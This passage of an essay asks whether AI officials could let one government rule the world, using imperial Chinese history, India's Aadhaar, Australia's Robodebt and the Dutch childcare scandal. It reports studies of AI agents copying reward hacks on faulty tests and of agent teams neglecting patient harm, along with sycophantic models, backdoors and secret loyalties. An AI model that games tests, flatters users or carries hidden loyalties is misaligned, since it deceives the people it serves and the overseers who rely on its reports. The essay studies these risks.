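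The earliest example comes from the last years of the Qin dynasty, in the third century BCE. According to the historian Sima Qian, the chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to revolt but was unsure whether the court would obey him. He brought the Second Emperor a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials present which it was. Some kept silent, some said a horse, and some said a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said deer. After that the whole court was terrified of him, and although the emperor could still give commands, nobody near him would risk telling him the truth.

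Niu compares this to the way developers train AI models on human ratings, which teaches the models to produce answers that people like. Researchers have found that such models often agree with users who are plainly wrong. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao made officials contradict what the emperor could see, whereas an agreeable model confirms what the ruler already believes. But in both cases accurate reports stop reaching the ruler, and with the model this happens even without an ambitious chancellor.

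After the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, Tang emperors needed to send military orders quickly, and the civil service was slow, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine could not affect his decision to approve a campaign if it arrived afterward. An official history records that their power came to exceed the chancellor's. Many AI systems now do a similar job when they search a large archive, rank the documents by mathematical similarity to the question, and use only the top few to write an answer. The reader doesn't see the other documents or why they were left out.

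The Hongwu Emperor of the Ming dynasty abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could make every decision himself. No one person could read all the reports, so a body of secretaries emerged who attached a proposed reply to each on a slip of paper. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own reply. Approving it was much quicker than working through the case from the beginning, so the draft usually became the decision. Niu expects officials to approve AI drafts in the same way, especially since fluent prose makes mistakes harder to notice.

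Niu chose these episodes because each isolates one way of losing control, so they cannot show how often rulers lost it. The Ming case matters most for a world state. Hongwu got rid of the minister he distrusted, but his successors still became dependent on secretaries because there was too much business for one person to handle. A larger population would create more business without increasing the ruler's capacity to attend to it. AI officials that record everything would give a world government far more to read than any emperor had, so it would have a greater need for a filter.

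Niu also looked for signs of the trap in modern data. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them, a country should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as its administration becomes more digital. Niu followed ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations index of online public services and a database of AI incidents drawn from the press and other public sources. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index's scale of 0 to 1, its chance of having any recorded incident the following year fell by about ten percentage points. The index did not predict the number of incidents per person.

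This is weak evidence. The main estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and a second method that reaches it uses only six of the countries. Few recorded incidents could also mean that the government had fixed its problems, and Niu admits that the data cannot rule this out. The index measures things like online forms and portals, which are poor evidence of whether AI stands between officials and their superiors. Many of the incidents in such a database also involve companies.

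One of Niu's remedies uses something AI systems can do and eunuchs would not. A system that searches an archive could list the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each, so that an auditor could see whether it regularly drops a certain kind of complaint. A Tang emperor had no list of delayed reports. But someone has to read these lists, and if a ruler gives them to another AI system, that system becomes a second filter.

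### How AI agents behave in groups

A world administration would need large numbers of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) that build on each other's work. Good behaviour by an agent working alone is a poor guide to how such a group will behave.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. In most experiments, agents could also see teammates' code, often labeled with whether an automatic check had accepted it.

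| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it worked alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

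These figures all come from one OpenAI model, though from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this was not enough to prevent further cheating while other agents could see how the rejected cheats worked. A third of the agents who saw the rejected work still cheated.

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

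Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Over three further rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

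The Gansu officials who invented droughts had to agree on a story and trust each other to stick to it, whereas Vaid's agents needed only a shared record. A shared record is part of the case for AI officials because it lets the centre inspect everyone's work, but if an abuse passes inspection, every office can see it and copy it.

Some models resisted copying cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A government might therefore hope to choose a model that does not copy misconduct, but it would have to test that model in its own setting, since other researchers, whom Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and most experiments began with a planted cheat, so they do not show how often an abuse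 would arise in real administration.

Another set of experiments concerns the neglect that Montesquieu expected of distant governors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of eight programmers and a manager that divided the work. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between treating enough of the sepsis patients and staying within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only 27 of the 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would bring the average to $1,445.

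Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two least capable. Greater capability did not always widen the gap. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17.

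Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but they explained the gap in the news task less well. An agent that ignores a fault outside its assigned part is, in a sense, obeying its instructions, but even perfect obedience of this kind can defeat the purpose of the person who gave them.

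Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of what safety required with one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals for clients whose aims were sometimes unethical. An ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect there on the model with the clearest gap. Governments have long used inspectors in the same way. The study covers only Anthropic's models, but it suggests that an AI bureaucracy would need some of the offices a human one needs, and that someone would have to decide what those offices protect.

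### When every official makes the same mistake

Large human bureaucracies have one protection that comes with size, which is that separate officials make different mistakes, and these partly cancel. Suppose a government asks every district to estimate its harvest, and each estimate has a typical error of 20%. Let N be the number of districts, all equally large, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The typical error in the total is then

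E = 20% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

| Correlation between errors | 100 districts | 10,000 districts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

With fully independent officials, the larger state estimates its total harvest ten times more accurately than the smaller one. A single AI model's errors would vary between districts because it reads different reports in each, but a correlation of only 0.1 between those errors would remove nearly all of this advantage.

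A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. If its estimates were off by the same 5% in every district, each would be much more accurate than the old official's, but the total for 10,000 districts would also be off by 5%, compared with 0.2% with the old officials. That would be an improvement for a government that sends relief to one district at a time, but a serious risk for one that has to decide how much grain the world should store.

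The same applies to rules. If 1,000 districts had to interpret a new law and each interpreter had a 5% chance of getting it wrong, an average of 50 districts would misread it, whether the interpreters were separate officials or copies of one model. With separate officials, the number would almost always be between 30 and 70. Identical copies would all read the law the same way, so one law in 20 would be misread in all 1,000 districts and the rest in none.

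Human officials also tend to make the same errors, because they share training and incentives. Qing magistrates, for example, erred in the same profitable direction. A mistake shared by every copy of an AI system is quick to correct once found, because a single update reaches them all. But it may be harder to find, since no neighbouring district decides the same case differently. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that officials with differing moral outlooks correct and complement each other, and that a bureaucracy without this variety might be less able to resist extreme policies.

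A government could run several models, which would help to the extent that their errors differed. A federation might do this more readily than a single state, because each member could choose its own model. Montesquieu argued that the sound parts of a confederation can reform the unsound ones, and his argument would then apply to software if the members did not all buy from the same supplier.

### AI officials that refuse unlawful orders

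In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents, including those serving as officials, be designed to obey the law. The agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and should refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. The proposal applies above all to governments, and to important laws such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

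The alternative, in their terms, is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only to keep its principal out of trouble. They compare it to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who sees only the penalties in the law. They contrast this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "internal point of view", in which people accept rules as a guide to conduct even when nobody would punish a breach. They claim only that developers can design an AI system to act as if it held this attitude, not that it can actually hold it.

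An example shows why they think ordinary liability would fail. A prison warden wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner, so he forges a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Under American law, the prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI warden did the same by deceiving the medical staff, and the state itself was immune from suit, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The remedy therefore has to come before the harm, in a rule that only agents shown to follow the law may hold such a post. Courts could also set aside the official acts of agents that don't meet this standard, and chip makers could design chips that block such agents from running.

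Earlier schemes of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code. Current models can read the statutes directly, and they have improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 never scored above a B in a 2022 trial on law school exams, whereas the company's o3 received several A+ grades in 2025, according to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues.

If replacing distant officials with AI systems worked, it would be the best AI-based answer to Montesquieu. The AI officials would follow public law instead of one person's will, and the law would keep its force in the furthest province without relying on fear. But this depends on who decides what the law is.

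An AI agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that no court would accept. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind a government never come before a court. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI official could lawfully reject one. They also worry that if a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every agent in the country, that judge would come under great pressure, and an honest mistake would affect every agent at once. They suggest panels of judges drawn at random from across the country.

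Participants at the workshop pointed out that legislators pass some rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively, so AI systems that applied every rule to the letter could change what those rules do. A developer would also have to choose whether a system follows a law's wording or its purpose, and that choice would apply automatically in millions of cases. Some participants feared that assigning legal duties to AI agents would draw attention away from the companies that make them.

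The difficulty is greater in a world state. The proposal assumes a legislature and courts that the executive does not control. Kant defined despotism as rule by someone who both makes the laws and carries them out, and such a ruler could legalise an order before giving it. The law-following officials would then obey, and the laws would keep the force that Kant thought they would lose in a world state.

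### Who can alter the model

Good laws don't protect people if someone can change the system that applies them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose operator has secretly instructed it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The customer thinks the agent works for him. A citizen who deals with an AI official, or a minister who commands one, could be misled in the same way.

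The supplier is one possible source of interference. Schmitz and Bryson warn that an AI system may favour its supplier's interests, and that a government that depends on it is open to blackmail. *New development* (2026), an article on AI agents in government, treats the contract between a government and its AI supplier as a separate agency problem, alongside those between users and AI systems and between senior and junior officials.

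Interference can also come from the government. Lawfare lists attempts by the US government to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that companies are poorly placed to police misuse because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. It also points out that an AI system that does exactly what its principal wants is catastrophic if that principal is staging a coup.

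A more insidious possibility is that nobody in government knows whom the system serves. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns of secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance the interests of a particular person or group. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes them from simple backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour. Backdoors are already feasible, and it cites research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would look for opportunities to advance those interests by itself. In the first half of 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable of this but might be in the near future.

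They recommend protecting the computers that developers use for training, checking the training data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use, but consider all these defences underdeveloped. An emperor's governor could also be secretly disloyal, but he controlled only one province, whereas corrupting a model used in every province would compromise the administration of them all.

In a human bureaucracy, the agency problem grows with territory because there are more officials to watch. With AI officials, a ruler most needs to watch the people who train the model, write its instructions and design the filters, and a world state need not have many more of them than a medium-sized country. That weakens one of the limits that Montesquieu and Rousseau described. But the harm that any of these people can do grows with the population under the system. Disloyalty in the provinces is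 less likely to cause the collapse that Kant predicted, while despotism becomes easier for whoever controls the model, whether or not that person is the official ruler.

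## What automated administration has done at national scale

Governments let software make decisions about millions of people long before current AI existed. Most of those systems only matched a fingerprint, compared two databases or applied a formula, and could not read a letter or follow up an excuse. They are therefore good evidence about what it costs to apply one rule to a vast population and what happens when the rule is wrong, but much weaker evidence about AI officials that interpret laws and judge cases.

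### A register of 1.3 billion people

Aadhaar, India's identity system, is the closest thing to a world register of people. It links a twelve-digit number to each resident's fingerprints, irises and face. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the system, issued the first number in September 2010. It had generated 1.447 billion by May 2026, according to its *Enrolment Dashboard* (2026). About 1.34 billion living people hold a number, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated* (2026). That is roughly a sixth of humanity.

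Once someone is on the register, checking their identity costs very little. UIDAI's *Authentication Dashboard* (2026) counts about 178 billion checks, more than 130 for each living holder. More than 3,100 benefit schemes and 360 public services use them, according to Construction World's *UIDAI Strengthens Aadhaar Authentication And Infrastructure*. A shopkeeper in a remote village can compare a customer's fingerprint with a central record in seconds, without going through a district or provincial office. For this one task, India has removed the layers of administration that Rousseau complained about. Enrolment still takes many people, and UIDAI lists 243,000 certified operators and supervisors.

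A check, however, establishes only that a person matches a number. Legislatures and ministries still decide who is entitled to what, and someone in the village still hands over the grain.

The register also has errors that UIDAI cannot easily find from the centre. UIDAI had deactivated about 25 million numbers of dead people by February 2026, but it has generated over 100 million more numbers than there are living holders. Most of the rest presumably belong to people whose deaths were never recorded in the database. Business Today's *Aadhaar still active for the dead* (2025) explains that UIDAI depends on death certificates and on notices from state governments or relatives. UIDAI also admitted that it does not track exclusions and has no figure for residents without a number.

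### Who gains and who loses from identity checks

The best evidence on the effects of such checks comes from the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, who ran large field experiments on leakage in two Indian states. Leakage is the share of public spending that officials and middlemen take before it reaches the people it is meant for.

The first experiment, published in 2016, took place in Andhra Pradesh, where the state government introduced payment smartcards that worked much like Aadhaar. Beneficiaries proved their identity with a fingerprint to an agent in their village, who paid them their pensions or their wages from a public employment scheme. The government let the researchers choose at random which subdistricts would get the cards first, and the researchers compared official payment records with what households reported receiving. *Identity Verification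 Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports the results of an experiment in Jharkhand, where the state government introduced mandatory fingerprint checks, also in a random order, at the shops that sell subsidised food.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| People in the study area | 19 million | About 15 million |
| Subdistricts in the random rollout | 157 | 132 |
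| Effect on leakage | Fell by about 41% in the employment scheme | No fall from the checks alone, but a large fall after a later reform |
| Effect on rightful beneficiaries | Faster payments and no loss of access | 1.5 to 2 million lost access at some point during the reforms |

Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand used similar technology but different rules for people who could not pass the identity check. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people without a card, and after two years the new system handled only about half of payments in the areas that had it. Jharkhand required people to pass the check to get food, and those who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less.

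Leakage in Jharkhand did not fall at first, probably because most of it did not involve false identities. A dealer could check the right customer's fingerprint, record a full ration and hand over less. The state later began using the electronic sales records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have, and sent him that much less. Dealers who had already sold that grain elsewhere were left short. Leakage fell, but some dealers passed the shortage on to their customers.

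The economist Jean Drèze and co-authors, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, object that summaries of the Jharkhand study implied there was experimental evidence that the checks reduced leakage. They are right about the randomized part of the study, which found no such reduction. The evidence that corruption fell comes from comparing results before and after the later reform. This is weaker evidence because other things could have changed at the same time. The evidence of harm to people without a linked number does come from the randomized comparison.

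For a world administration, Andhra Pradesh is the more encouraging case. It suggests that a government can control distant agents better without harming the public, if it accepts some fraud in order to pay everyone who is entitled. Jharkhand shows how a government trying to save money can stop one kind of theft by shifting the loss to the people it was trying to protect. Even if the share of people wrongly excluded stays the same, their number grows with the population. A check that shuts out one person in a thousand would exclude 1.3 million people in India and 8 million worldwide.

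### How Robodebt multiplied one error

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to try to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme's central calculation was a single division, which did not require AI.

Australian law based a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight. The department had the fortnightly figures that recipients declared, and the tax office had the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. When the two did not match, the system told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply or could not account for it, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period and treated the result as actual income.

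An example with invented figures shows the mistake. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing. The employer reports $16,900 for the year. The system averages this over all 26 fortnights and so counts the person as earning $650 a fortnight while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the supposed overpayment is $250 a fortnight, or $3,250 in all. The scheme then added a 10% penalty, even though the person owed nothing.

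The department had compared the same records for years without causing a scandal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, explained that officers used to pick out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They looked for an innocent explanation and asked employers for details if they found none. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about fifty times the old rate. It had shifted the work of finding out what people had really earned to the recipients themselves.

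Many of them could not do it, because the notices went back as far as five years, the department's own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The staff who designed the letters left out a telephone number for the compliance division so that people would respond online. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

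Automation also removed a useful limit. When each review took an officer's time, the department had to concentrate on the files most likely to contain a real debt. The automated scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, although the Royal Commission thought the old reviews had probably already recovered most of the money owed for those years. Because each extra notice cost almost nothing, the department had little reason to leave out files that were unlikely to contain a real debt.

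*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report in which an Australian Senate committee called for a royal commission into the Robodebt scheme, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the present government puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Even 433,000 people is about 1.7% of Australia's population, and the same share of the world's population would be almost 140 million people.

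### How Robodebt ended

The department's software carried out the Robodebt policy exactly, and the problem was deception near the top rather than disobedience by officials in the provinces. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year did not mention averaging, stated that no new legislation was needed, and falsely claimed that how income was assessed would not change.

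In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, one had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission. The other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. Because software had taken over thousands of decisions from front-line staff, a few senior people were able to hide a fault that affected every decision.

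The fault became public quickly. By the end of 2016 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. Ministers attacked the critics. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that members of an independent tribunal rejected averaging in many individual appeals. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the software went on applying the same formula to everyone else.

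A challenge in the Federal Court finally stopped the scheme. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone, and later that month the court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all the debts that had relied on averaging.

Repairing the harm is taking much longer. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered claims. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, those who want an individual assessment are expected to start receiving payments only in mid-2028. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It has instead cost more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

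Current AI might have avoided the original mistake. A system that could read payslips and bank statements, and telephone employers, could have given every file the kind of review that officers once gave to 20,000 a year. But it would have helped only if the people in charge had wanted the right answer. The lawyers had already identified the problem, and a correct method would have recovered far less money than the government had promised.

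### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software selected people for investigation but did not decide what they owed. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and later checked whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier cases to give each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Applicants could score higher because they did not have Dutch nationality. The officials could not see why the model had selected a particular family, so their review did little to correct the selection. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

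The rule that came next ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded back the whole year's benefit instead of the missing part. A family that had received €10,000 and lacked proof of a €200 payment could owe the full €10,000. The tax authority also labelled many parents as deliberate offenders and refused to let them repay in affordable instalments. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the number rose considerably as more came forward.

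It is uncertain how much of this harm the model caused. Some of the worst cases began when investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped payments to its clients as a group, which required no risk score. The Dutch case is nevertheless more relevant to modern AI than Robodebt, because the model had learned its criteria from data. Anyone who knew the Robodebt formula could show by hand calculation why a debt was wrong, but Dutch parents had never seen their risk scores and could not check them this way.

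Not all institutions outside the tax authority helped. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families, with little immediate effect. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept investigating, together with two members of parliament, one from a governing party. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month.

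The Australian government calculated Robodebt debts with one formula, so it could cancel them together. Dutch families lost money through different combinations of selection, investigation and missing paperwork, and the Dutch government has had to reassess their cases one by one. A world administration that used machine-learning models and discretion could face the same difficulty with far more people.

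### What governments now use AI for

The most detailed public record of current AI use in government comes from the United States. On 14 April 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, published the combined 2025 inventory of the agencies' AI uses. It lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

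Estimates of how much US federal AI use grew in 2025 differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% over 2024, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* uses a later and fuller count for 2024. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. The federal inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so it understates the government's use of AI where secrecy is greatest.

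The entries also vary too much for their number to show how far AI has replaced officials. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) counts 70 uses for translation, such as a tool for border officers without an interpreter. It also lists a planned system to predict which new prisoners will misbehave, and another to judge the suicide risk of callers to a veterans' crisis line. Most descriptions are about a sentence long. An OMB official told a conference covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. That figure measures only access, so it doesn't show how much work the staff give the chatbot or whether it does the work well.

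Some uses are meant to reduce control loss. The same official suggested that AI could compare policy documents with the president's orders to check that agencies carry them out as he intended. The Department of Health and Human Services already uses tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with orders against diversity programmes. A president could never read every grant application, but the tools can check each one against his policy, even if the staff who process them disagree with it. Sanders and Schneier argue that critics of this use object mainly to the policy, since agencies are supposed to follow executive orders. But it matters more that an order is lawful when it can be enforced in thousands of small decisions.

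Federal agencies classify 445 of the uses as "high-impact", and OMB requires minimum safeguards for them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that over 85% of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of the required information about risk. The category covers only AI that forms "the principal basis" for an outcome. Agencies lowered the classification of 32 uses between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them because the AI did not meet that test. An official who approves nearly every AI recommendation still formally makes the decision, as the Ming emperor did when he approved his secretaries' drafts in red ink.

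Brookings also reports that nearly 60% of the AI uses with a known status were still on trial or in preparation. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational uses for which agencies gave details, so dependence on suppliers is already common. Agencies often build early versions themselves but seem to need outside companies to use AI on a large scale.

Automated administration has mostly saved less than claimed. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut costs, planned to use AI to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The September 2025 essay *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, judged that DOGE had saved little and produced few successful examples of automation.

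Other governments have announced more ambitious plans. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi presented a programme worth 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, to automate all its government processes by 2027. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Neither announcement included a measured effect on errors or fraud. Albania could test its promise by comparing the prices it pays and the number of bidders before and after the change, ideally while keeping some contracts under the old procedure.

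None of this is an experiment like those in India that tests current AI instead of fingerprint checks and counts the people it wrongly turns away. Current models can do much more than the systems behind Aadhaar and Robodebt. Such results are lacking because governments adopted these models only recently and publish little.

### Correction from outside the administration

The failures in Australia and the Netherlands are a biased sample for estimating how often automation goes wrong, because they became famous only where journalists could publish, claimants could sue and parliaments could investigate. A government without those checks might run a similar scheme for decades without outsiders learning how many people it had harmed. Even in India, which has a free press and independent courts, the national identity agency kept no count of exclusions, and the estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people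 lost food benefits in Jharkhand came from university economists.

Officials inside the administration sometimes knew enough to correct the errors but lacked the power or the motive. In Australia, the department's lawyers warned it before the scheme began, and senior officials later had their own reputations to defend. Outside institutions could eventually force a change without the permission of those who had made the mistake, though they did not always see the problem sooner.

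The legal remedies are fairly well known. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts can examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposes a body to audit automated decision systems. Sanders and Schneier point to a 2016 French law that requires the government to tell people when an algorithm has decided their case and to let them appeal to a human. Canada requires a risk assessment before an automated system makes administrative decisions.

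A world administration could afford to have people review appeals. Suppose it made one important decision a year about each of 8 billion people, and 1% of them appealed. If each reviewer handled 500 cases a year, the administration would need 160,000 reviewers, or one for every 50,000 people. A country of 25 million would need 500, the same proportion. Size therefore creates no special obstacle to appeals, but a government that automates to save money has a reason to make them difficult, as the missing telephone number in Australia showed.

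However, appeals of this kind correct one case at a time, and Robodebt continued despite many successful ones. Stopping a faulty rule takes a court or legislature that can bind the whole administration. Robodebt was an instance of despotism, in Kant's formal sense, within a republic, because the executive replaced parliament's rule about fortnightly income with its own and enforced it. A case in the Federal Court could end it because the government did not control the judges. A world state could have such a court, but if its ruler took control of it, citizens would have no foreign government or court to turn to.

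## Watching a whole population

A government can enforce its laws only against people whose conduct it can see. Rousseau thought the rulers of a large state saw very little, because they had no time to look for themselves and their subjects were strangers to one another. Modern dictators have a similar problem. Xu (2020) points out that they do not know in detail how each citizen feels about the regime, so they cannot tell whom to repress and whom to win over with benefits.

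Secret police forces tried to watch whole populations using informants and files, but they needed people to read the files. In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, Bencherif (2026) repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had far too few staff to read all the reports it received each day.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so, and find "pockets of disloyalty" before they grow. If he is right, a world government could know its subjects better than a village headman knows his neighbours. But he is describing future systems, and the evidence so far comes from much simpler ones.

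### From collection to action

Surveillance of a population has four steps. A government collects data, matches it to named people, predicts which of them are dangerous, and sends someone to deal with them.

Collecting data on people depends more on money and legal power than on AI. The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026) reports that Iran makes people register their phones and SIM cards, and that security cameras across the country, including privately owned ones, send the government a live feed. Bencherif cites a March 2026 study which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance. The researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduced crime, and many stood in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise.

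AI has already made a large difference to identification, because no office of clerks could compare every face in a crowd with millions of photographs. Chinese police also track people through their phones, using small boxes that imitate a phone mast and record every phone that passes. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes a man who wore a balaclava and goggles to a Beijing protest in November 2022, and changed his jacket in some bushes to lose the plainclothes officers who seemed to be following him. The police had detected his phone near the protest. They rang him the next day, and twenty minutes later three officers knocked on his door.

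Predicting who will commit a crime is harder than identifying who committed one, because there is no photograph of the crime to match. Governments usually still need people to act on this information, although they can send a warning text or cut off a SIM card automatically.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition helped Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

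Simply comparing unrest in places where the police have more and less AI would mislead, because police buy more AI where there has been unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in a prefecture's unrest led it to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more AI the following quarter. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but does not depend on what the police own. They used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather measures and their combinations for the conditions that best predicted unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

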